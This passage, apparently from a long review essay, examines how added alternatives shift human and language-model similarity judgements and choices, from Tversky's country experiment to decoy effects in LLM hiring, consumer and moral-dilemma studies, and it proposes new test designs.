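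Luce and Raiffa also describe a case in which an arbitrator considers how far each party falls short of the most it could have received. Suppose two people have to divide £100 and the arbitrator awards £50 each. The arbitrator then learns that a rule prevents the first person from receiving more than £50. An equal split would now give the first person the maximum and leave the second £50 short of her £100 maximum. An arbitrator who wants both to bear some disappointment might change the award to £40 and £60. The rule removed only options the arbitrator had already rejected, but removing them changed which division was fair by the arbitrator's standard.

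### Options and wording as evidence

In *Options as Information* (2014), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie applied the information argument to a well-known experimental result. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

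Few people know how many entries a music dictionary usually has, so someone who sees only the intact dictionary can't tell whether 10,000 is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Someone who sees both learns that dictionaries with 20,000 entries exist, which makes 10,000 look rather small. In Sher and McKenzie's model, a rational buyer uses the options she is shown to update her beliefs about what is typical, and then values each option accordingly. This is enough to produce the pattern in Hsee's prices.

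They also point out that these prices don't show anyone reversing a preference, because the people who saw one dictionary never compared it with the other. But their model predicts that real reversals can occur when people evaluate three or more options together. If a third dictionary has 100,000 entries, both of the others look small, and a buyer might reasonably decide that an intact cover matters more than the 10,000 extra entries.

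Their earlier *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) makes a similar case about wording. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent descriptions of a glass, but the speaker's choice between them is evidence about its history. Speakers are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that someone has drunk from it.

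How much anyone should infer from a list depends on who chose it and how. A shop's complete stock is fair evidence of what is typical. A salesman's selection is weaker evidence, because he may have included the £90 dictionary to make the £40 one look cheap. A list that a tester generated at random is no evidence about the market. But the respondent may not know that it was random, so testers who want to rule out the possibility that it treated the list as evidence have to tell it how they made the list.

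### The objection that the options were never the same

Someone who thinks comparisons have fixed answers can accept all these examples by describing the options more fully. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple when others remain, so the polite guest was never inconsistent. Likewise, tea with a respectable host is a different option from tea with someone who offers cocaine.

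Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop this reply into a general method for criteria that depend on the menu, and indicate how to extend it to information. They treat each choice as a pair (x, A), meaning option x taken from menu A. They then write

(x, A) ~ (x, B)

when taking x from A and taking x from B do not differ in any feature that the chooser's criteria mention. Choices that are the same in this sense have to be treated as the same option when we test for consistency. For the polite guest, taking an apple from a tray with two apples is equivalent to taking one from a tray with five. If he takes an apple over a pear in one case and a pear over an apple in the other, politeness can't explain the difference.

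If a chooser could declare every menu different from every other, no option would ever appear twice, and any set of choices would count as consistent under this method. So someone has to decide which differences count, and that requires knowing what the chooser is trying to do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore conclude that their reformulation removes the apparent inconsistency from Sen's examples but doesn't answer his main point, that nobody can judge consistency from the choices alone.

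Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond to Sen by making the test of rationality conditional on an external norm. For the fruit tray, we could first rule out whatever politeness forbids and then check whether the guest took the best of what remained. One advantage is that an observer can check the norm separately from the preference.

### Which shifts the arguments justify

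Both arguments hold only under certain conditions, and each suggests a control. If the alternatives changed an answer by changing the respect in which the options were likely being compared, the change should disappear when the question names that respect. If the alternatives changed the answer by giving the respondent information about the options, the change should disappear when the respondent already has that information. The table applies these controls to some of the examples.

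| Change to the list | Effect on the likely respect | News about the options | Is a new ordering justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A daffodil and a school bus join the lime and the canary | Makes colour more likely | None | Yes |
| The same, but the question says "in taste" | None | None | No |
| Snails join the steak and the fish in an unfamiliar restaurant | None | The kitchen is probably good | Yes |
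| The same, but the diner already knows the kitchen | None | None | No |
| A stapler joins Sweden, Poland and Hungary | None | None | No |
| The same countries appear in a random new order | None | None | No |

The stapler might still affect some similarity ratings. All the countries on the list may seem a little more like Austria than before because, unlike the stapler, they are countries. But Sweden and Hungary are both countries, so this gives no reason to change their order.

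The order of the options could be informative if the list were a ranking, for example if a shop listed its best-selling phones first. A respondent who has been told that the order is random or alphabetical has no such reason to let it affect the answer.

The purchasing agent was justified in switching storage plans only if plan C gave it new information, such as what storage usually costs.

For factual comparisons, a change of answer can be reasonable under the information argument, but that does not make both answers right. A respondent who is unsure which of two rivers is longer might sensibly switch after picking up a clue from the rest of a quiz.

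### Naming the standard

Anyone who defends a changed answer by saying the standard changed should be able to say what the standard is. "Sweden is most like Austria" and "Hungary is most like Austria" contradict each other if they use the same standard, but "Sweden, going by political system" and "Hungary, going by region" were both reasonable answers in the 1970s. If a respondent names only a country, the user has to guess the standard and may use the answer for a purpose for which it is wrong.

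A named standard also lets a tester check the model's explanation. Suppose a model picks Hungary when Norway is in the set and says it was comparing regions. The tester can put Poland back in Norway's place and ask which country is most like Austria in region. If the model still picks Hungary, its explanation fits its behaviour. If it goes back to Sweden, region doesn't explain the original change. This check matters because it is easy to justify almost any answer after the fact with a respectable standard, as Goodman's argument about shared properties shows.

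Demanding a complete list of features and weights would be too strict. People combine many features when they judge similarity, and the students who saw four prongs in an ambiguous drawing may not have realised that the drawing beside it had influenced them. But a respondent can usually name the main consideration, or say that the answer depends on whether the user means politics or region. It can usually also explain what it learned from the alternatives. The diner can explain that the snails made him trust the kitchen, and the waiter could then correct him if the snails were tinned.

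## Whether the alternatives shift models' similarity judgements

We can test a language model as the Austria experiment tested people, by replacing one candidate and checking whether its answer about the others changes. To interpret the result, we need to know how people do on the same test, and the human finding is less reliable than its fame suggests.

### How firm the human result is

Evers and Lakens repeated Tversky's experiments with larger groups and registered their plan in advance. In two of their four studies, people saw drawings of faces and chose which of three was most similar to a neutral face. One of the three frowned, one smiled, and the third either frowned or smiled, depending on the group. The other two studies used 20 sets of countries like the Austria set. They tested both kinds of item on Dutch students and on Americans recruited online.

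Everyone answered each item twice, first by choosing the most similar candidate and then by ranking all three. The ranking avoids vote-splitting, because someone who chooses Norway can still rank Sweden above Hungary. So Evers and Lakens counted how often people ranked one of the two fixed candidates above the other, and ignored where they ranked the third.

The choices shifted by an average of 4.75 percentage points in the direction Tversky predicted, but the rankings barely shifted. An online atlas of replications, in its entry for Tversky's paper, lists the effect in the rankings as 0.41% and not significant. That figure comes from the same people's second answers, not from a separate failed experiment.

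The table gives the shift in percentage points for each study, and a positive number means a shift in the predicted direction. The choices column has one number for each of the two fixed candidates.

| Study | Shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 254 Dutch students | −6.3 and 0.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, 202 Americans online | 13.8 and 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Countries, 198 Dutch students | 5.6 and 9.8 | −1.2 |
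| Countries, 201 Americans online | 1.2 and 7.4 | 1.2 |

The Americans who saw faces are the exception. Evers and Lakens suggest that this result was either a fluke or a sign that diagnosticity works only for features people can see, such as a mouth, not for those they have to recall. But the Dutch students saw the same mouths and showed no effect.

The country studies are the better guide to what a language model might do with text. In nearly every set, separate groups sorted the countries differently when the third country changed, so the first step of Tversky's explanation held. But the rankings didn't reflect the new groupings. On the Austria item, the Dutch students chose Sweden 20 points less often with Norway on the list than with Poland. Yet they ranked Sweden above Hungary 8.5 points more often with Norway there, which suggests that Norway had merely drawn choices away from Sweden.

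Pooling the four ranking results gives an estimated effect of 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25, so these data don't rule out a small effect.

Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnosticity*, suggest that the effect may also be hard to reproduce because it competes with an opposing attraction effect, so the result depends on which third item the experimenter picks. In *Context effects in similarity judgments*, Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues tested this on 210 people with drawings of spirals. Two candidates differed equally in size from the target, one larger and one smaller, while the third varied. When the third spiral matched the target about as well as the candidate on its own side (larger or smaller), people favoured the candidate on the other side. When it was clearly a worse match, they favoured the candidate it resembled.

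Their model of this result starts from s(x,y), the similarity of two items on their own. It adds a weight φ for context that helps people focus on the comparison, and a weight δ for context that distracts from it. If A and B are equally similar to the target T, and C is a third item on A's side, A's final score exceeds B's by

[s(C,A) − s(C,B)] × [φ·s(A,T) − δ·s(C,T)]

The first bracket is positive because C is more like A than like B. If δ is larger than φ and C matches the target as well as A does, the second bracket is negative and B comes out ahead. As C becomes a worse match, s(C,T) shrinks until the second bracket turns positive and A comes out ahead.

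Vote-splitting could explain B's advantage here, since people made choices without ranking the options, but it can't explain A's. A second experiment with lines gave the same pattern when the third line was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter.

A model that behaved like people on the Austria question might therefore shift by about five points or not at all, so a null result wouldn't show that its similarity judgements differ from people's.

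### An early test on models varied the direction

In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, which newer ones have since replaced. They used a different experiment, by Tversky and Gati, in which people rated less prominent countries as more similar to prominent ones than the other way round.

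Uprety and colleagues had eight models rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20, with each pair in both orders. They used four temperatures and three wordings: "assess the degree to which" one country is similar to the other, "is A similar to B?" and "how similar are A and B?" For each of the 96 combinations of model, temperature and wording, they tested whether scores were higher when the less prominent country came first.

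A setting counted as human-like if the difference was significant at the 5% level, but not when a single prompt asked for both directions. The second condition applied because most people would give the same score twice if they saw the two questions together. The paper's text reports 9 such settings, but its table lists 8.

Even if direction made no difference to any model, 96 tests at the 5% level would produce 4.8 significant results on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least 8 would be about 11%, and of at least 9 about 5%. They weren't independent, because the same models rated the same countries in similar prompts, and this makes a cluster of false positives more likely. The smallest p-value in the table is 0.017. With 96 independent tests and no real effect, we would expect the smallest to be about 0.01.

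Three of the eight settings also used the wording "how similar are A and B?", which treats the two countries alike, so the contrast model gives little reason to expect an asymmetry there. Uprety and colleagues conclude that the models largely showed no significant asymmetry. That conclusion is safer than their further claim that GPT-4 matched people at one of the four temperatures.

The prompts never mentioned a third country, so the study's counts can't show whether adding one to the contrast set would have changed the scores.

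### Triplets and odd-one-out questions

Triplet questions show the respondent three items. In an odd-one-out question, the respondent picks the item that fits least well. In an anchored question, one item is a reference, called the anchor, and the respondent picks which of the other two is more similar to it.

The third item in an odd-one-out question is the context for the other two, and replacing it can change a model's answer without changing how similar the model judges those two to be. Suppose a model gives dog and poodle a fixed similarity of 9, dog and wolf 7, wolf and poodle 5, and anything paired with a teapot 0. It keeps the most similar pair together and rejects the remaining item. It therefore rejects the teapot from dog, wolf and teapot, but if a poodle replaces the teapot, it rejects the wolf because dog and poodle have the higher score.

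Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, assume fixed scores of this kind. They collected 35,000 anchored judgements from each of 77 open-weight models about 128 everyday things, such as lions, banjos and cars. For each model, they then arranged the 128 things in a 30-dimensional space so that the distances fitted its answers as closely as possible. Each thing has one position regardless of what it is compared with, so the map can't show similarity changing with context. They also report that anchored and odd-one-out questions lead to comparable maps. This is weak evidence against a large context effect, though shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in a map built from thousands of answers.

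*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models with people on 2,539 anchored word triplets. At least 17 people judged each triplet, and on average they agreed with the majority 82% of the time. When prompted, some of the larger models agreed with the majority about as often. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 82% of triplets and Gemma 2 9B on 83%. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model agreed on 44%, which is no better than guessing.

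Linhardt and colleagues also measured, without using the prompt, which candidate's internal representation was closer to the anchor's. By this measure, the same small Qwen model agreed with people on 80% of triplets in its best layer. So if a small model changes its answer when a candidate changes, the cause could be difficulty with the question format rather than a change in its similarity judgements.

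One triplet in Linhardt and colleagues' study had "cat" as the anchor and "rat" and "meow" as candidates. Most people chose "meow", but in every base model (one not further trained to follow instructions), the representation of "cat" was closer to "rat" than to "meow". People seem to have judged similarity by association, and the models by category. Linhardt and colleagues point out that the task doesn't specify the type of similarity, so neither answer is a mistake. Adding "hamster" or "purr" to the candidates might have changed which type people or models used, but the study didn't keep a pair fixed while varying the other candidates.

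One test for context effects needs only anchored questions. If each item has a fixed similarity to the anchor, a respondent who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found in *Similarity in context* that people reliably break this rule by judging the anchor more similar to C than to A.

Studdiford and colleagues' data may allow a rough version of this check. There are about a million possible anchored questions about 128 things, and a random 35,000 of them should include the three questions needed for each of roughly 1,700 tests per model. With only one answer to each question, a cycle could be noise, because a model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of the tests. A proper check would therefore repeat the questions.

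### Similarity conditional on a reference image

Researchers who work on images have gone further and made the similarity score itself depend on context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, start with vision models that represent each image as a vector, which is a list of numbers. They score the similarity of images i and j, given a context image c, as

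s(i,j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

Here x_i and x_j are the vectors for the two images, and A_c is a matrix of weights that a small network computes from the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product and the context has no effect. Otherwise the context gives some features more weight and others less, much as diagnosticity does in the contrast model.

One example uses pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two pictures show vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, it picks the canoe, as people did. Across the models tested, including context raised accuracy in predicting people's choices by up to 15%.

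This resembles the Austria experiment less than it seems to. The people who supplied the data saw a central image surrounded by eight others, and picked the two most similar to the central one. Born and colleagues later rearranged these answers into triplets. The deer therefore corresponds to Austria, the item the others were compared with, and not to Norway. A model with one fixed score for how much each picture resembles a deer might also have rejected the canoe. The version without context did worse at least partly because it had no information about the deer.

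Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, changed the context in which people rated images of medical samples and household objects, then trained vision models on the ratings. The models' performance differed widely between contexts, although the conference abstract gives no figures. This suggests that context effects in people can reach a model through its training data, which is different from a trained model changing its answer when the candidates change.

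### The missing test

There appears to be no published replication of the Austria design on a current language model. The test would be cheap to run.

Models have probably read about the original experiment, so its countries are a poor choice of material. A tester could write 200 new sets instead. In one set, the target might be a dolphin and the two fixed candidates a shark and a dog. If the third candidate is a horse, the natural split is between sea and land animals, which puts the dolphin with the shark. If it is a tuna, the natural split is between mammals and fish, which puts the dolphin with the dog. The tester should ask the model to sort each four into pairs in a separate conversation, and keep only the sets where the third candidate changes which fixed candidate the model pairs with the target.

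The main question would list a third item but not allow it as an answer: "Here is a list: shark, dog, tuna. Which is more similar to a dolphin, the shark or the dog?" This prevents the tuna from drawing answers that would otherwise go to the shark. Asking the ordinary three-way question as well would show how much this vote-splitting adds to any shift in the models' judgements.

Each set needs four lists: the shark and the dog alone, and the same pair with the horse, with the tuna, or with something irrelevant, such as a stapler. It also needs three versions of the question: one without a stated basis for comparison, one with "in where it lives", and one with "in what kind of animal it is".

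A list of three has six orders, and the question can mention either the shark or the dog first, which makes 12 arrangements. Five answers to each arrangement give 60 answers. The list of two has only four arrangements, so it needs 15 answers to each to reach 60. With four lists and three questions, that is 720 answers per set and 144,000 per model, about four times as many as Studdiford and colleagues collected from each of their models.

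For a single set, the difference between the horse and tuna lists would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to conclude much about dolphins. But the average over 200 sets would have a standard error of about 1 point, even if the true effect varied by 10 points from set to set. That is small enough to distinguish a shift of 4.75 points from one of 0.41. If the tester can read the model's probabilities directly, the repeats are unnecessary and the log-odds shift is the better measure.

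The three views of comparative answers predict different results:

| Change | Answers are fixed | Answers depend on the alternatives | The model has no settled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna in place of horse, no respect named | No shift | Shift from shark to dog | Shifts with no consistent link to the groupings |
| Tuna in place of horse, respect named | No shift | No shift | Shifts remain |
| Stapler added to shark and dog | No shift | No shift | Shifts |
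| Same list in a new order | No shift | No shift | Shifts |

The most useful of these controls is to state in the question the respect in which things are compared. If a model's answer still shifts from shark to dog when the question includes "in where it lives", the shift can't be justified on either of the first two views.

If a model showed no shift in any row, that would fit the first view but wouldn't refute the second. The model might have a strong default, such as always comparing animals by biological class, and one tuna in the list is weak evidence that the asker meant something else. The tester could strengthen the evidence by listing eight sea creatures and asking again. In another version, the tester could tell the model that a computer had picked the extra items at random, which should undo any shift that came from treating the list as a clue.

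Testers also need to choose the third item carefully, given what Yearsley and colleagues found with spirals. A tuna resembles a dolphin about as much as a shark does, but a sea urchin is a much worse match and might make the shark seem more similar to the dolphin instead of less. A tester who mixed the two kinds of item could find an average effect near zero even if both strongly affected the model's judgements.

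## Decoy and compromise options in models' choices

Researchers have already tested how a third option changes models' preferences, though not their similarity judgments. They offer two options, add a third, and measure how the first two options' shares of the model's choices change. A model follows the human pattern if a decoy raises the share of the option that beats it, or if an extreme option raises the share of the option it leaves in the middle.

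### Hiring a nurse

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter and pick one candidate. In one task the job was nursing, and the candidates had these years of experience:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

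The control set included only the target and the competitor. The prompt described the two skills as equally important, so each candidate should be chosen about half the time. The treatment set added the decoy, who had a year less experience than the target in both skills but more patient care experience than the competitor.

Because models tend to favour certain places in a list, Valkanova and Yordanov tested all six orders of the three candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and took 100 answers from GPT-4 for each order. When the order was decoy, competitor, target, GPT-4 almost always chose the target, but it almost never did when the decoy was removed. That change alone raises the target's average share across the six orders by about 17 percentage points. Some of it could be position bias, though, because removing the decoy moves the competitor to first place.

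Averaged over the six orders, the decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs in GPT-3.5 and for all but mechanical engineer in GPT-4, where the average rise was larger. These rises violate regularity, so vote-splitting can't explain them. But four of the six jobs used the same numbers as the nurse, so they are closer to one test with four job titles than to four separate tests.

This result would follow from a simple rule that gives each candidate one point for every rival they beat on each skill. In the control set, the target and the competitor get one point each. With the decoy added, the target gets three points, two for beating both rivals on patient care and one for beating the decoy on clinical decision-making. The competitor gets two, both for clinical decision-making. The target now wins, although neither candidate's record has changed. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention,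 and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) analyses a rule that adds up ranks in this way and shows that it can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect.

### Moving the third candidate

Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the third candidate every combination of qualifications. Candidates worse than the target in both respects generally helped the target, and those worse than the competitor helped the competitor. Candidates worse than both the target and the competitor had little influence, as in experiments with people. For mechanical engineers, GPT-4 did not show the effect with the original decoy, who had a master's degree while the target had a PhD, but it did when the decoy also had a PhD.

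Some of the added candidates were better than the target, for example with four and seven years of experience, but had no work permit, so the recruiter couldn't hire them. An option like this is called a phantom decoy, and it tends to make people choose the option it beats more often. The models showed the same tendency, but less consistently than with ordinary decoys.

Adding a candidate with one year of clinical experience and eight years of patient care makes the target the most balanced of the three. This raised the target's share of choices in GPT-4, which is the compromise effect, but the evidence for it in GPT-3.5 was weaker. Counting how many rivals each candidate beats on each attribute can't explain the effect, because all three candidates would get two points in total. When the added candidate was the most balanced, the target's share fell sharply.

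The decoy's gender also affected GPT-3.5's choices, although only the word "his" or "her" in the description indicated it. The decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target only when both had the same gender. In two jobs, a male decoy made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose the woman who was better than him. For GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference on average, but with only six jobs, the test could easily have missed an effect.

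Valkanova and Yordanov also added a long warning to the prompt, with an explanation of both decoy effects, a worked example and advice to the recruiter to compare candidates in pairs. The warning made no significant difference on average. In GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for some other jobs.

### Base models and tuned models

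A year earlier, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, had asked whether this behaviour comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, in some cases also with human feedback. The models chose among frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each described by a price and a quality rating. The score was the share of answers that picked the target with the decoy present, minus the share without it. Itzhak and colleagues calculated it separately for cases where the target was the more expensive of the two original options and cases where it was the cheaper one.

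| Model | Training | Score, dearer target | Score, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | Base | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Base | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.24 | −0.03 |
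| GPT-4, with one unrelated example in the prompt | Instructions and human feedback | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies cognitive biases. The table only partly supports this for decoys. Five of the ten scores for tuned models are positive, and only two are above 0.2.

A negative score can result from random answering. A model that answers at random picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so it scores 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17. DaVinci's scores are very close to that, and Itzhak and colleagues found that it nearly always chose whichever option came last. A model that has a fixed ranking and ignores the decoy gets a score of 0. The rise from DaVinci to DaVinci-003 may therefore mostly show that the tuned model's choices had begun to depend on what the options said.

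When offered two options without the decoy, Flan-T5 chose the more expensive target nearly every time, so adding the decoy could hardly raise the target's share. The model then sometimes chose the decoy, which is a worse mistake than the attraction effect because the decoy cost even more than the target and was no better. These choices lowered its score to −0.18.

Later work has sometimes overstated these results. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites them as its evidence that decoys affect models' choices, and describes them as consistent with shifts of 20–30% in people. Most of the tuned models' scores were well below that range.

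### New products and simulated customers

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, asked several GPT models for choice probabilities and reported attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion effects. In the repulsion effect, a decoy lowers the share of the option that beats it. The pattern across decoy positions differed somewhat from the human one. The models were also sensitive to context when they wrote suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of choosing. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether any of these effects was large enough to matter to a user.

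Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a different result with invented products. They made digital twins, language models that answer as particular people would, by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The 501 people and their twins each made three choices among printers, televisions or phone plans: one between two products, one that included a decoy, and one that included an extreme product that made the target the compromise.

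The table gives the estimated effect of each addition in log-odds. A positive number means that the target did better.

| Respondents | Decoy added | Extreme product added |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | 0.06 (p = 0.38) |
| Digital twins | −0.24 (p = 0.10) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

People showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither group showed the compromise effect, and adding the extreme product made the twins less likely to choose the target.

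Peng and colleagues describe this as a sign that the twins are too rational. But the twins also chose the target far more often than people did overall, so the target's share may have had little room to rise, as with Flan-T5. The fall in its share needn't be a context effect either. Suppose a twin always chooses the television with the best picture. If there are two, it chooses the better, more expensive one. If a third is better and more expensive still, it chooses that one instead, so the middle television loses share even though the twin's ranking hasn't changed.

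### Shopping agents and reasoning models

Some of the larger experiments on shopping agents were not designed to test decoy or compromise effects. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and finds that the models were much more sensitive than people to ratings, prices and persuasive messages. The agents chose between pairs of products, so the experiment could not have revealed an attraction effect.

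*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* includes simple dominance tests, which check whether an agent chooses a product that is clearly better than the rest. An agent can pass such a test and still be vulnerable to a decoy. For example, GPT-4 could reject the weakest nurse every time, but its choice between the other two could still depend on whether that nurse was included.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) provides some evidence from a simulation of commuters in which language models reasoned in words about which road to take. Few simulated travellers took an inferior road, but its presence moved traffic towards the better road. This is a less direct test than a one-off choice, because travel times in the simulation depend on what the other travellers do.

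*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested four Qwen 3 models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning didn't reduce the influence of context on their choices, and in two of the models it increased that influence. This is the closest evidence on whether reasoning helps models resist decoys, but the contexts were cues about why someone was buying, and decoys may work differently.

### How stable the effects are in people

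A model that shows no attraction effect may still resemble people, who don't always show it either. Valkanova and Yordanov cite experiments by Dumbalska and colleagues (2020) among the evidence that a badly placed decoy can have no influence on people's choices or even reverse the attraction effect. They also mention two sets of failed replications from 2014, one of them in *The Limits of Attraction*. The psychologists who first reported the effect replied that it reappears if experimenters keep to the main features of the original design. This claim is narrower than saying decoys generally work, but it may well be true.

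*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) summarises research in which the compromise effect was stronger when people had to choose an option, were under little time pressure or lacked information. Peng and colleagues' results fit the finding about time pressure, as people as a group showed no compromise effect but those who took longer to choose did.

A single menu is a poor basis for comparing models with people. If people show repulsion on that menu, a model that shows the textbook attraction effect is behaving less like them. A better comparison uses many decoy positions and gives people and models the same menus. Xie and colleagues made this kind of comparison, using maps of the effect across decoy positions. Peng and colleagues gave people and models the same menus but didn't vary the decoy's position systematically.

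### Imitation, recognition or inference

Models might show these effects because they have learned to imitate the many human choices and recommendations in their training text. If so, base models should show the effects too, since they learned from the same text. The base models that Itzhak and colleagues tested mostly didn't. This is weak evidence against imitation because a base model may fail at the question format, as the smallest Qwen model did with similarity triplets. The tuned models could also have learned the pattern from human feedback.

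For the digital twins, Peng and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to simulate each person while accounting for human cognitive limitations and biases. The people showed an attraction effect, but the model did not reproduce it even with these instructions.

The failure makes more sense if models show decoy effects when they recognise a textbook experiment. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern with default options, which people tend to keep because they are already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous study of organ donation but none in a less familiar scenario about choosing a green energy supplier.

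Bose (2026) designed an experiment to separate a model's recognition of a known psychological effect from a general tendency to show it (*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*). Each task came in a textbook version and a version with invented content, and the prompt either named the effect or presented the task as routine. In one task, the model saw five scripted agents give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt presented the textbook task as routine. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed them 83.3% of the time in the textbook version and 39.2% of the time in the version with invented content. Two Llama models almost never followed the group in any of these conditions.

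Bose didn't test decoys. In the hiring study, the long warning both named the decoy effect and instructed the model to avoid it, so the warning's failure doesn't show what naming the effect alone would have done.

A model could also be drawing reasonable conclusions from the options it is offered, as Sher and McKenzie suggest the buyers of music dictionaries did. Another of Bose's results shows why a model's existing knowledge matters here. When Bose put a number in the prompt before asking for an estimate, the number had no influence if the question was about a real fact, but almost completely determined the answer if the quantity was invented. Bose points out that a rational respondent with no other information might also rely on the number.

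This is a poor defence of the choices in the nurse task. The prompt already stated how important the two skills were, and the decoy gave the recruiter no information about the other candidates' records. If anything, the decoy is some evidence that patient care experience is easier to find than clinical experience, which would be a reason to prefer the competitor.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by putting decoys into Bose's design. Suppose the choice is between two invented water pumps, rated on two invented scales:

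- If the effect depends on recognition, it should be weaker for the pumps than for phones with prices and quality ratings, and naming the effect in the prompt may bring it back.
- If it comes from inference, it should disappear when the prompt states how much a point on each scale is worth and that a computer chose the third pump at random.
- If it comes from imitation, the model should show repulsion with decoys in the positions where people show it.

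If an effect passed the first two tests but didn't match the human pattern in the third, that would suggest a different cause, such as a habit of counting how many rivals each option beats. The tester should also measure the target's share counting only answers that chose the target or the competitor. A model that answers at random then scores zero, which avoids the problem with DaVinci.

### Choosing a compromise that wasn't there before

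In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes an existing option more likely to be chosen by putting it in the middle. Adding a compromise is different because the new option is itself the middle one.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 moral dilemmas. About half the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest described situations an AI system might face. Each began with two conflicting actions, A and B. Option C was a compromise that kept part of what mattered on each side, and option D changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone whom A and B had ignored. Five people judged each dilemma. Fifteen models answered five differently worded prompts with the options shuffled, and each model's most common answer counted as its choice.

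People and most models chose the compromise more often than any other option, but the models' choices depended heavily on who had written the alternatives. The table shows how often each group chose C or D.

| Author of the alternatives | People | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers (164 dilemmas) | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 (143 dilemmas) | 62.2% | 82.0% |

Combining the two rows gives about 61% for people and 60% for models, so from the totals alone, they would have seemed to agree almost perfectly. Models may prefer the way other models write. Choi and colleagues caution that the human writers and GPT-5 worked on different dilemmas, which could be part of the cause. The prompts also stressed ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict, which may have encouraged respondents to choose a compromise.

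A model that picks A from the original pair and C from the longer list is consistent if it ranks C above A and A above B. To find out whether adding C and D changed the ranking of A and B, we need to compare the odds between A and B before and after. The share of choices that goes to C or D isn't enough, because if those two take half, the rest could still split 30% to 20% in favour of either A or B.

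Choi and colleagues also measured how the values behind the choices changed. In the film dilemmas, for example, the share of selected values classed as wisdom rose by 5.8 percentage points in people and by 5.2 to 8.6 points in the seven models shown. This could happen because compromises express wisdom more often than the original actions do, even if no person's or model's preference between A and B changed.

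Some evidence suggests that a new option can change how people judge the original pair. Choi and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one other person. People were much less willing to divert the trolley in the standard version after the study introduced the option of sacrificing themselves. A similar test on models would describe the compromise, explain that it is no longer possible, and ask for a choice between A and B. This would be a moral version of the example of the candidate without a work permit. Because the model couldn't choose the compromise, any change in its answer would have to come from how it judged A and B.

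## How far added options and neighbouring items move a verdict

A decoy gives a chooser at least a poor reason to favour the option that beats it. An option worse than both original options gives no such reason, and the recruiting models' choices barely changed when Valkanova and Yordanov added candidates of that kind. But probabilities are a more sensitive measure than choices. In several experiments from 2026, a model's probabilities moved when experimenters added an option hardly anyone would pick, and its verdicts changed when it judged other items in the same prompt.

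### A portfolio worse than both others

Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, then added a third portfolio with a lower expected return and more risk than either. Seven of the models were open-weight and five were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the model had to answer with its next token, without reasoning first.

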